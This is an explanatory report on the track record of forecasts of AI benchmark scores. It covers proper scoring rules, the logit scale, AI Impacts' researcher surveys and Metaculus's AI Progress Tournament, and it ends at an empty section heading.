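# Multi-year forecasts of AI benchmark scores: their track record and how far it can be trusted

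## What a benchmark forecast is and how it is scored

A benchmark forecast is a prediction of how well artificial intelligence (AI) systems will score on a named test by a given date. Researchers, professional forecasters and members of the public have recorded many such predictions since 2016, and enough of the dates have passed to compare them with the actual scores. An earlier example appeared in 1995, in the first edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. They plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) treats this as an exception in a poor record. Chess had an accepted rating scale, but most early forecasters were trying to predict machine intelligence in general, which nobody had a way to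 measure.

### Benchmarks and the state of the art

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the usual kind as a curated collection of questions and answers. MMLU, released in 2020, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and a system's score is the share it gets right. The language model GPT-3 scored about 43% when the test came out, against roughly 90% for human experts, and GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND. Other benchmarks consist of longer tasks. In SWE-bench Verified, an AI system has to repair faults in real software, and its score is the share of problems it solves.

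A high score on a test of reasoning does not prove that a system can reason. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which compares 53 models on 56 benchmarks, points out that researchers have validated few benchmarks, if any, as measures of the concepts they are meant to measure. Forecasters can largely ignore this problem because they only have to predict the score, but it matters to readers who want to use the forecasts to learn about a system's ability to reason or program.

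The state of the art is the best score on a benchmark reported by a given date under stated rules. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) computes it as a running maximum over all models, so it never falls. The rules matter because a model's score on a task like software repair depends on its scaffold, the surrounding program that gives it tools and manages its steps. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simple scaffold, while the best public scaffold known to use the same model got 62.2%. Two forecasters who expect the same progress in AI could therefore give forecasts 29 points apart if they assume different scaffolds.

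### The forms a forecast takes

The simplest forecast is a point estimate. Pimpale and colleagues predicted that by January 2026 AI agents would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best available scaffold. A point estimate is easy to check, but it leaves out how sure the forecaster was. For example, readers can't tell from the 87% figure whether a score of 80% would have surprised the forecasters.

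A full distribution fixes this, and forecasters usually give one as a few percentiles. In January 2026, Cotra forecast the length of software task that the best AI agent would complete with a 50% success rate by the end of the year, measured in the hours a human engineer would need. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile about 15 and her 80th about 40 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

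A forecaster can also state the probability of passing a threshold. Sarma and colleagues give the example of whether an AI system will score above 90% on MMLU by 2025. A full distribution already gives the probability for any threshold. Cotra's percentiles, for instance, imply a 20% chance of more than 40 hours.

The last common type of forecast fixes a score level and predicts the year it will be reached. These forecasts are hard to grade because events that come early enter the record first. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* looked at 41 questions about dates on the forecasting website Metaculus. Only seven had an answer, and in six of those the event had come sooner than forecasters expected. The paper warns of a selection effect, which makes this weaker evidence of excessive caution than it seems: an event that forecasters expect in 2040 can be in the record today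 only if it came early. A fairer method is to score all 41 questions at one cut-off date, using the probability each forecast gave to the event happening by then.

Every forecast has a horizon, which is the time between making it and the date it refers to. The research organisation METR also publishes what it calls "time horizons" for the AI systems it tests, which this report calls "task time horizons" to avoid confusion. METR's researchers time human experts on a set of software tasks, then fit a curve for an AI agent's chance of success against the time the humans took. The agent's task time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter figure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. It describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on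 the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Cotra's January forecast, for example, predicted a task time horizon of 24 hours and had a forecast horizon of eleven and a half months.

Someone must then resolve the question by deciding what happened. Gruetzemacher and colleagues ask that forecasting targets be well specified and possible to evaluate unambiguously, but this is hard to arrange. By March, Cotra thought her January median was far too low. A model released in February had already measured about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66), and she now guessed more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities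 are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Cotra's January median and March guess are both above 16 hours, so METR's tasks cannot reliably show which was closer. A resolver could use harder tasks, but the same agent might well measure differently on them. The forecast's grade therefore depends on which tasks the resolver accepts, and the same problem recurs whenever scores approach a test's maximum or its makers revise it.

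### Scoring rules

In a hypothetical example, the best score on a benchmark of programming tasks is 40% in January 2024, up from 15% two years earlier. A forecaster predicts the best score as of January 2026, using a normal distribution centred on 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points. This gives a 16% chance of a score above 70%. The best score in January 2026 turns out to be 75%.

For a question with a yes or no answer, such as whether the best score would pass 70%, the standard measure is the Brier score, which Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace to a paper of 1950:

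Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a person who always says 50% gets 0.25.

The log score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

log score = ln(p)

A higher log score is better, and a perfect forecast scores 0. (Waghmare and Ziegel put a minus sign in front, so that lower is better.) The log score penalizes confident mistakes far more than the Brier score does. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if she is right and loses 2.3 if she is wrong. A forecaster who gives 0% to an event that happens gets a log score of minus infinity, while the worst possible Brier score is 1.

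Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Some sensible-looking rules are not. Suppose a forecaster's score were the probability they gave to the correct outcome, and the question was whether a fair die would show a six. The honest answer of 17% would score 0.72 on average, but an answer of 5% would score 0.80, so forecasters would do better by exaggerating. Under the log score, the honest answer does better, averaging −0.45 compared with −0.54 for the exaggerated one.

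For a full distribution, p in the log score becomes the density at the true value, which is the height of the forecaster's curve there. An alternative is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. Lower is better. For a point estimate, the CRPS equals the distance between forecast and outcome, so we can use it to compare full distributions with single-number forecasts.

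The outcome percentile is the place of the true value in the forecaster's own distribution:

outcome percentile = 100 × F(x)

F(x) is the probability that the forecast gave to a result no higher than the true value x. A single outcome percentile can't show how good a forecaster is, since even a perfect forecaster's outcomes will fall throughout the range. Many percentiles together can test calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about a tenth of outcomes fall in each tenth of the percentile range, and *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* used this even spread to test for bias. On questions about scores, a cluster of outcomes near 100 means that forecasters expected too little progress, and clusters at both ends mean that their ranges were too narrow. Calibration alone shows little skill, because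 a forecaster can achieve it by giving very wide ranges every time. Proper scoring rules measure calibration and sharpness (the narrowness of the ranges) together, as *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) notes.

The remaining measure is skill against a baseline, a mechanical forecast such as no change or a continued trend:

skill = 1 − (forecast's error ÷ baseline's error)

A skill of 1 means the forecast was perfect, 0 means it did as well as the baseline, and a negative number means it did worse. In the invented example, the no-change baseline is 40%. The trend baseline is 65%, because the best score had risen by 25 points in the previous two years.

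| Measure | Working | Result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, "above 70%" | (0.16 − 1)² | 0.71 | 0.25 for saying 50% |
| Log score, "above 70%" | ln 0.16 | −1.83 | −0.69 for saying 50% |
| Log score, full distribution | ln 0.01295 | −4.35 | −4.61 for a flat curve from 0% to 100% |
| CRPS, full distribution | area formula for a bell curve | 9.9 points | 10 points for the trend's bare 65% |
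| Outcome percentile | share of her curve below 75% | 93 | 50 if the outcome hits her median |
| Skill against no change | 1 − 15/35 | 0.57 | 0 for a tie |
| Skill against the trend | 1 − 15/10 | −0.50 | 0 for a tie |

The two scoring methods rate the same forecast quite differently. On the threshold question, the forecaster scored much worse than if she had given a 50% probability. Had the question asked about a benchmark score of 55% instead of 70%, she would have given a 69% probability and received a Brier score of about 0.10, so the result depends a good deal on the choice of threshold. Her full distribution beats the flat curve, which Metaculus uses as its "chance" baseline, but that baseline is very weak for a benchmark forecast. The state of the art cannot fall below the 40% already reached, so a flat curve from 0% to 100% wastes two-fifths of its probability on impossible scores.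 A flat curve from 40% to 100% would have scored −4.09, better than her distribution did.

Skill scores also have a technical flaw. According to *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019), they are generally not proper, even when the underlying scoring rule is. Suppose a baseline gives an event a 90% chance, so its Brier score is 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. A forecaster who believes the chance is 50%, and who is graded on the ratio of her error to the baseline's on that one question, should answer about 99%, because dividing by 0.01 multiplies her error by 100 if the event happens. The practical remedy is to average the errors over all questions before dividing, which shrinks the distortion as the number of questions grows.

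### The logit scale

All the errors so far were in percentage points, but a point probably doesn't represent the same amount of progress everywhere between 0% and 100%, because a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. When a system can do only the easiest few, even a large improvement lets it do few new ones, and near the top few tasks are left. In the middle, many tasks are just beyond the system's ability, so a small improvement lets it do many more. Scores therefore tend to follow an S-shaped curve as systems improve.

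Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, build this into a formula, which they fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the steepness of the curve, and σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The logit scale reverses σ by converting a score p to ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of success. The formula then becomes a straight line, logit(p) = α(C − D), so equal steps on the logit scale correspond to equal steps in capability if the formula is right.

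On this scale, 2% becomes −3.89 and 4% becomes −3.18, a rise of 0.71. Scores of 10% and 20% become −2.20 and −1.39, a rise of 0.81. The rise from 2% to 4% is therefore nearly as large as the rise from 10% to 20%, although it is only a fifth as large in percentage points. It is also as large as a rise from 50% to 67%. The odds of success roughly double from 2% to 4% and from 10% to 20%.

The formula simplifies by compressing everything a model can do into one number. Ho and colleagues report that it predicts scores fairly well on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, with an average R² (the share of variation it accounts for) of 0.71. Low scores need careful interpretation. Random guessing earns about 25% on a four-option test, so the useful range starts there. On a test of 100 questions, a rise from 2% to 4% is two more right answers, which could easily be luck. Scores of exactly 0% or 100%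 have no finite logit, so *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) moves scores slightly away from the endpoints before converting them.

The choice of scale can change how a forecaster is judged. In the invented example, continuing the trend on the logit scale gives a prediction of 72% rather than 65%. That is much closer to the actual score of 75%, so the forecaster's own prediction looks worse by comparison. The logit scale also gives more weight to misses near the top. Predicting 90% when the score turns out to be 98% is an error of 8 points, or 1.69 logits, while her 15-point miss is only 0.69 logits. Outcome percentiles and the Brier scores of threshold questions are the same on either scale, which is a good reason to report them alongside the other measures.

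### From one score to a panel

A forecaster's score on one question isn't enough to show whether she is any good. The invented outcome landed at the 93rd percentile of her distribution, but even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see outcomes that high 7% of the time, and has about a three in four chance of seeing at least one over twenty independent questions. Luck can also make a bad forecaster look good. On Metaculus' points scale, when an event with an 80% chance happens, an overconfident forecaster who said 99% gets 99 points and one who correctly said 80% gets 68. Over many events with an 80% chance, the first forecaster would average −34 points and the second +28.

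Commentators tend to pick out surprising results. *Forecaster's Dilemma* describes how judging forecasts only after extreme events discredits skilful forecasters and favours those who always predict extremes. The remedy is to score every question in a set fixed before the answers are known.

A retrospective panel is a dataset of old forecasts by several groups, at several horizons, matched to outcomes and scored by one rule. Building it takes many decisions about matching and weighting. The experts whom Gruetzemacher and colleagues consulted in 2020 ranked the validation of earlier forecasts among the field's highest priorities. The scoring rule has to be chosen before the results are known, because, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out, different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Sarma and colleagues caution that people who are well calibrated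 on short-term, well-specified questions may be poorly calibrated on long-term, vague ones. A panel with both short and long horizons can test part of this concern by showing how much accuracy declines as the horizon grows, but it can't test the effect of vagueness because it includes only questions that someone could resolve.

The small number of forecasts is a harder problem. *Validation of point process predictions with proper scoring rules* (2021) notes that an average score over a small set of forecasts usually has a large uncertainty. Benchmark questions also provide fewer independent tests than their number suggests, because one strong new model can raise the best score on a dozen benchmarks in the same week. Pimpale and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single common factor accounted for about 80% of the variance in models' scores across benchmarks. Metaculus typically adjusts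 the weight of a tournament question that is highly correlated with others in the same tournament. A panel needs a similar correction, because fifty forecasts for the same December are not fifty independent tests of the forecasters' judgement.

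## Surveys of machine learning researchers since 2016

The research project AI Impacts has run the longest-running source of such forecasts, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, four times. The survey had 352 respondents in 2016 and 738 in 2022, all of them authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In 2023 the organisers added four more publication venues and received 2,778 responses. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) analyses these responses. The latest edition, from December 2024, had 1,580 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts released its results only in September 2026, when the outcomes of some forecasts were already known.

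In 2023 the organisers paid respondents $50 each, and 15% of those they reached took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* compares this with 4% for a larger survey of AI researchers. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. The low response from industry could affect the forecasts, since company researchers may know of unreleased systems. However, Grace and colleagues found that citation counts had no significant effect on forecasts of human-level AI.

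### Milestones and the wording of questions

Respondents forecast when AI will be able to do particular tasks, rather than what it will score on benchmarks. The 2016 survey had 32 tasks, ranging from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. The 2023 survey had 39, of which each respondent saw only four. A task counts as feasible once a leading laboratory could build a system to do it within a year, even if no laboratory wants to. This makes the forecasts difficult to grade, because a task that nobody has attempted may still be feasible. A few tasks refer to a real contest, such as the Putnam mathematics competition, but others depend on a grader's opinion, for example of a school history essay.

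The organisers asked every timing question in two ways. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Both sets of answers should imply the same probabilities over time, but they don't. One question in 2023 asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulates the raw answers. The median respondent asked for years gave 20 years for a 50% chance, while the median respondent asked for probabilities gave 30% for 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years.

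After curve fitting, the two wordings gave 17 and 34 years. Grace and colleagues did not know which was more accurate, so they weighted them equally and got a date of 2047. Changing the target had an even larger effect. When the survey asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the date became 2116, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. (The questions also had different lead-ins, which may explain part of the gap.)

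For the narrower tasks, the effect of wording is less consistent. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023) compared ten of them and found that asking for a probability instead of a date gave later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier for two. One of the five was writing a song that reaches the US top forty. Respondents asked when the chance would reach 50% answered ten years, while those asked for the chance within ten years answered only 27.5%. The results of a retrospective panel that uses one wording therefore partly reflect that wording.

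The forecasts also change considerably between surveys. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues resurveyed people who had answered in 2016 and found that their combined date for human-level AI had moved from 2062 to 2076 (*Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers*, 2022). In AI Impacts' own surveys, the date moved only from 2061 to 2060 between 2016 and 2022, then to 2047 in 2023. Forecasts for narrower tasks changed much less. Across the 32 tasks included in both 2022 and 2023, the average date moved one year earlier, though the dates for 11 tasks moved later.

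### Scoring the 2016 milestones

Levermore graded all 32 of the 2016 milestones in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. Since the definition of "feasible" gives a laboratory a year to build the system, he used the probabilities respondents had assigned to the first five and a half years. He checked whether anyone had publicly done each task by February 2023. He used only the answers in which respondents named dates, because the earliest date in the other version of the question was 2026.

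Eight of the milestones were due, in the sense that the median respondent had put the 50% point within five and a half years.

| Milestone | Years to a 50% chance | Ruling in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 | Achieved |
| Beat the best humans at new Angry Birds levels | 4 | Not achieved |
| Group images of unfamiliar kinds of object | 4.5 | Achieved |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players | 5 | Not achieved |
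| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 5 | Not achieved |
| Sort much longer lists than those in training | 5 | Achieved |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 5 | Achieved |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | 5.5 | Not achieved |

Four of the eight had happened. So had six milestones that respondents expected later: transcribing noisy speech, making video of a scene from a new angle, writing simple Python programs, explaining moves in computer games, and answering two kinds of open-ended question. The total of ten was close to the nine or so that Levermore estimated the respondents had expected, but they were less accurate about which tasks would come first. He judged that AI had moved faster than they expected in text and code, and slower in games and robotics. The Angry Birds milestone had not been met, but he thought this was mainly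 because no laboratory had seriously tried.

Levermore first calculated a Brier score of 0.19. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Two days after publishing, he changed two rulings in response to comments. He had counted StarCraft as achieved, but the best system had beaten 99.8% of players, not the champions. He had counted explaining game moves as not achieved, but a reader pointed out that ChatGPT could do it for chess. The changes raised the score to 0.21.

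All of that rise came from the ruling on explaining moves. Levermore had rounded each forecast down to 10%, 50% or 90%. The ruling on StarCraft made no difference because its forecast was 50%, which scores the same whether or not the task is achieved. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the task isn't achieved and 0.81 if it is. Twenty-four of the 32 milestones had a forecast of 10%, and reversing the ruling on any one of them changes the average score by 0.025.

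Several of the other rulings were debatable. Levermore counted transcription as achieved because OpenAI's Whisper system performed nearly as well as professional transcribers, but another reader found it did worse than a typical person on noisy, accented speech. A researcher at AI Impacts objected to the Python ruling because the milestone required a system to work from a specification and some examples, whereas language models had seen sorting programs in their training data. Others thought AI could already translate as well as an untrained bilingual person. Levermore later accepted that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released that February, could write a good school essay.

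| Rulings | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Transcription, Python and explaining moves not achieved | 0.14 |
| Levermore's first version | 0.19 |
| Levermore's revised version | 0.21 |
| Revised, with the essay achieved | 0.24 |
| Revised, with the essay and translation achieved | 0.26 |
| Always saying 50% | 0.25 |

Two disputed rulings are therefore enough to make the researchers score worse than someone who said 50% every time. That constant forecast is also easy to beat. Giving every milestone the same 28% chance, which matches the respondents' expected total of nine, would have scored 0.22, almost the same as the revised 0.21. Levermore worried that his rounding had penalised the researchers, but using straight lines between their 10%, 50% and 90% points also gives 0.22.

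Levermore found that the researchers' forecasts would have scored worse if all their dates had been 1.5 times as far away (0.26) or 1.5 times as close (0.29), so in 2023 there was little sign that the forecasts were generally too late or too early. When he reassigned the forecasts to milestones at random, they scored 0.31. That result somewhat overstates the researchers' skill at ranking the tasks, because the average over all possible reassignments is about 0.27.

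A second scoring could test many more forecasts. For 28 of the 32 milestones, the median respondent's date for a 50% chance of success was within ten years, so those dates had arrived by the summer of 2026. The scoring could also use the answers that gave probabilities, since the first date they covered has now passed.

### From individual answers to a pooled date

Levermore took the median answer to each question directly. The dates that AI Impacts publishes go through two more steps. Its researchers first fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each respondent's three points. It gives that person's probability for every year. They then average the curves:

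pooled F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] ÷ n

Fᵢ(t) is respondent i's probability that the task will be feasible by year t. The published date is the year when the pooled curve reaches 50%, which generally differs from the median of the respondents' own dates.

The first step is crude because a gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through three points. Adamczewski shows one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, where the fitted curve gives 99.98%. He refitted the data with curves that match all three points exactly, and the pooled result hardly changed. The poor fits would matter more for scoring individual respondents.

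The averaging has a larger effect. Suppose five respondents give probabilities of 2%, 5%, 10%, 60% and 95% for some task by 2040. The mean is 34% but the median is 10%, because two confident people pull the mean up. For 2080, the same five give 30%, 90%, 95%, 99% and 100%. One sceptic pulls the mean down to 83%, while the median is 95%. Averaging therefore produces a flatter curve, with more probability on very early and very late dates. Adamczewski found this pattern in all six questions he plotted.

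For machines that can do every task, the averaged curve reaches a probability of 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. Adamczewski's preferred curve uses medians and reaches the same levels in 2048, 2073 and 2103. His curve also merges in the answers about occupations, so the difference can't be attributed to medians alone. He has very low confidence that the median is the better choice. The early part of the curve matters most for a retrospective panel, since only early dates have passed. A panel that uses averages will give the researchers more credit for any milestone that arrives surprisingly soon.

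### Tasks that AI had already done

The blogger Scott Alexander, who was grading the same milestones as Levermore, noticed that respondents to the 2022 survey still placed several of them about five years away. ChatGPT achieved some of these within months of the survey, and Alexander thought AI had clearly achieved at least one before the results came out. He suspected that the researchers' decent score on the 2016 milestones had been luck.

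Levermore agreed that many of the 2022 forecasts looked bad. Some had moved in the right direction, and the median forecast for when AI would answer open-ended factual questions had dropped from ten years to about three. But he had already judged that AI could do this, so the correct forecast was zero years.

The survey itself may be part of the explanation. The organisers repeated every task from 2016 whether or not they thought AI had achieved it, and asking how many years remain implies that a task has not been achieved yet. Respondents may also have read the milestones more strictly than Levermore did. Even the graders disagreed about translation and Python, so a researcher who thought AI had not yet achieved those tasks was not necessarily ignorant of the field. Still, a forecaster who is wrong about the present is at a disadvantage, and a benchmark question avoids much of this problem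 by stating the current best score.

### The famous mathematics problem

In 2023 the survey added a harder milestone: an AI system must solve one of a given list of long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics without further human help. The examples include the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Respondents in 2023 gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2050. In the December 2024 survey the median was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

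Todd writes that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow, though formal validation could take several years. He adds that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. If the Navier–Stokes solution holds, the survey's median forecast was about 28 years too late. The error is slightly larger under the survey's definition, because the task became feasible up to a year before anyone did it.

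Other forecasters expected an earlier date, though few expected 2026. The median forecast among the 17 people who answered Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035, even though the question also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, gave a 7% chance by December 2027, which would earn a Brier score of 0.86 if the event happened by then.

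The median alone isn't enough to tell how surprised the researchers should have been. If the chance of a solution were the same every year, a median 30 years away would imply about a 4% chance in the first 21 months. Among 39 milestones, a well-calibrated group would see one or two events that unlikely. The mathematics problem also isn't representative of the other milestones, some of which robots probably still can't do.

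The miss shows that a large sample offers little protection against a mistake most respondents share, because averaging a few hundred answers cancels out only individual errors. Todd attributes his own error partly to expecting a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. If many of the researchers expected the same gap, their forecasts will also be too late for related milestones, such as routinely proving theorems fit for top journals, which the 2023 respondents put 22 years away.

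## The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned forecasts that are easier to check than those in the AI Impacts surveys. Most of them concerned numbers that would be public on a fixed date, whereas graders of the survey forecasts had to decide whether a task had become feasible. Metaculus ran the questions as a tournament that began in December 2020. The company Hypermind ran them in parallel, under a $121,124 contract that Open Philanthropy recommended.

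The 111 questions covered benchmark records, computing power, counts of new research papers and economic indicators such as the market value of Google's parent company. Many of the benchmarks tested vision, for example ImageNet (naming what a photograph shows) and COCO (finding the objects in an image). Others tested language, for example SQuAD 2.0 (answering questions about a passage).

The tournament had three rounds of about 30 questions, on dates roughly six months, one year and two years away. Further questions covered dates as late as December 2026. Metaculus offered $50,000 in prizes: $23,500 for the best forecasters in single rounds, $20,000 for the best across all three and $6,500 for essays. The longest-range questions did not affect the forecasting prizes, though entrants had to answer them to qualify. Metaculus wanted those answers to measure how accuracy changes with the horizon,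 but entrants had little financial reason to work hard on them.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023), by Javier Prieto of Open Philanthropy, analyses the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto graded the "Metaculus Prediction", a combined forecast that gives more weight to people with good records and then makes the result more confident. He used its value when each question closed, about two months after opening, so the actual horizons of the three rounds were about 4, 10 and 22 months. His analysis does not cover the tournament's longest forecasts.

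### Opposite errors that cancelled out

To test for bias, Prieto checked whether the outcome percentiles were spread evenly, after reversing the scale for questions where a lower number meant faster progress. He used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the share of outcomes below each percentile and the share expected there. The largest gap was about 13 percentage points. With 69 questions, it would need to exceed about 16 points to be significant at the usual 5% level, so he found no evidence of an overall bias.

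The categories look very different when separated:

| Category | Questions | Mean outcome percentile | Mean log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 63 | 0.79 |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 37 | 1.21 |
| Computing power | 10 | 24 | −0.60 |
| Number of papers | 17 | 23 | 1.00 |

Forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and papers. Their economic forecasts were also somewhat high, but that error could be due to chance. The difference in forecast errors between benchmarks and the other categories was statistically significant, though less clearly so for economic indicators.

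Prieto suggested that AI might be advancing surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while attention and economic effects lag behind. He also saw problems with this reading, since the supercomputers in the questions mostly run scientific simulations and the number of papers over six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. The two worst misses on computing power were for graphics card performance per dollar. Forecasters expected 63 and 69 points per dollar, and the results were 41 and 23. The shortfall was probably due to supply shortages and cryptocurrency miners driving up prices, so it is weak evidence about forecasts of AI.

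### Where the benchmark bias came from

The benchmark result is often the one people remember from this tournament, but it depends heavily on the horizon. Grouping the 32 questions by the date they asked about gives this:

| Date asked about | Time after closing | Questions | Mean outcome percentile | Outcomes in the top quarter of the forecast | Outcomes in the bottom quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
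| June 2021 | 4 months | 11 | 77 | 7 | 2 |
| January 2022 | 10 months | 10 | 65 | 5 | 1 |
| February 2023 | 22 months | 11 | 47 | 3 | 4 |

An unbiased forecaster would average 50, with two or three outcomes in each of the top and bottom quarters. The underestimate is large at four months and absent at 22 months. The groups are small and most of the benchmarks appear in more than one row, so the trend could be partly luck. Still, the tournament provides no evidence that its forecasters underestimated benchmark progress over two years.

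The main problem at short horizons seems to have been that forecasters were too confident nothing would change. For COCO in June 2021, the middle half of the forecast ran only from 57.3 to 57.6. About a month after the question closed, researchers published a better system, and the record reached 58.7, at the 97th percentile of the forecast. Prieto noted that the jump was not surprising given the longer trend. For COCO in February 2023, the middle half was 5.3 points wide, and the outcome fell inside it.

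The median forecast for SQuAD was slightly too low for the first date and too high for the next two. It was 90.74% for June 2021, 91.05% for January 2022 and 91.85% for February 2023, while the best score was 90.94% on all three dates. Forecasters expected the record to keep rising, but it had stopped, perhaps because researchers had lost interest in the test.

Across all horizons, only 10 of the 32 outcomes fell in the middle half of the forecast, when about 16 would have if the forecasts were well calibrated. The ranges were too narrow as well as too low.

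### What a score of 0.701 means

For the log scores here, Metaculus takes each forecast's plain log score and subtracts the score of a flat distribution over the range of answers that the question allows. A forecast that does as well as the flat distribution therefore scores 0. The forecaster in the earlier hypothetical example, with a plain log score of −4.35 against −4.61 for the flat distribution, would score 0.26.

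The tournament's mean score was 0.701, and about 70% of the forecasts scored above zero. If the scores use natural logarithms, the forecasts typically gave the true value twice the density that a flat curve would. With base-2 logarithms, the figure would be 1.6 times. Metaculus has used both, and Metaculus (2022) announced a switch from base 2 to natural logarithms on its tournament leaderboards. Either result is modest, because a flat curve is a weak baseline.

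The mean for all continuous questions on the site was 2.17. Prieto thought the AI questions might be harder, or might have attracted less or poorer work despite the prizes. The comparison is also somewhat unfair because he scored forecasts at closing time, and many of the AI questions closed a year or more before the answer was known, which is unusually early for Metaculus.

A few questions have a large effect on the mean. Without the two on graphics cards, it would be 0.93. Among the benchmark questions, four with scores above 5 account for nearly all of the total, and the other 28 average only 0.04, about what a flat curve would score. Removing only the best results is a harsh test, but one of the four gives reason to doubt them. It was about the best score on the video game Montezuma's Revenge in February 2023. The median forecast was about 1.48 million and the answer was 43,791, yet the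 forecast scored 5.34. The answer lay exactly at the bottom of the permitted range, where the combined forecast had a tall, narrow spike. The log score depends only on that spike, whereas the CRPS would have penalised the much larger amount of probability placed on scores over a million.

Metaculus had run an earlier series of AI questions in late 2019 and early 2020, answered by a mix of its top forecasters and AI safety experts. Prieto found a mean log score of 1.766 on the continuous questions, and no evidence of bias. That score is higher than the one for the tournament's public entrants, but it is weak evidence that the selected group was better, because the questions were different and only 11 continuous questions in the series had resolved. If their scores varied as much as the tournament's, a gap of this size could easily be chance.

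### Accuracy and the forecast horizon

The tournament's organisers had hoped to learn how accuracy changes with the horizon. Prieto tested this by fitting a straight line to the 69 scores:

log score = a + b × horizon

A negative b would mean that forecasts with longer horizons were worse. His 95% confidence interval for b ran from −0.002 to 0.002, and he reported that the score did not change with the horizon.

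The interval is wider than it looks, because Prieto measured the horizon in days. A slope of −0.002 a day is a loss of 0.73 a year, slightly more than the mean score of 0.701. The data are therefore equally compatible with forecasts that lose their whole advantage over a flat curve in a year and with forecasts that improve by the same amount. Prieto was more careful in his own summary, where he reported "no strong evidence" of worse performance at longer horizons. The test could have detected only a very steep decline, because individual scores ranged from −8.07 to 6.82, with a standard deviation of about 2.2.

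The averages for the three rounds, 0.80, 0.56 and 0.73, also show no clear pattern. Prieto counted days until Metaculus resolved a question, which was sometimes long after the date in the question. Metaculus' *What will the value of the herein defined Object Detection Performance Index* (2020) concerned June 2021 but resolved in November, so it entered the regression with a horizon of 281 days instead of 121. A flat curve is also easier to beat when the permitted range is wide, so if the question writers allowed wider ranges for distant dates, scores could stay level while the forecasts missed by more. A panel that combines several records would do better to compare errors on the same benchmark at different horizons.

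### Earlier analyses of Metaculus' AI questions

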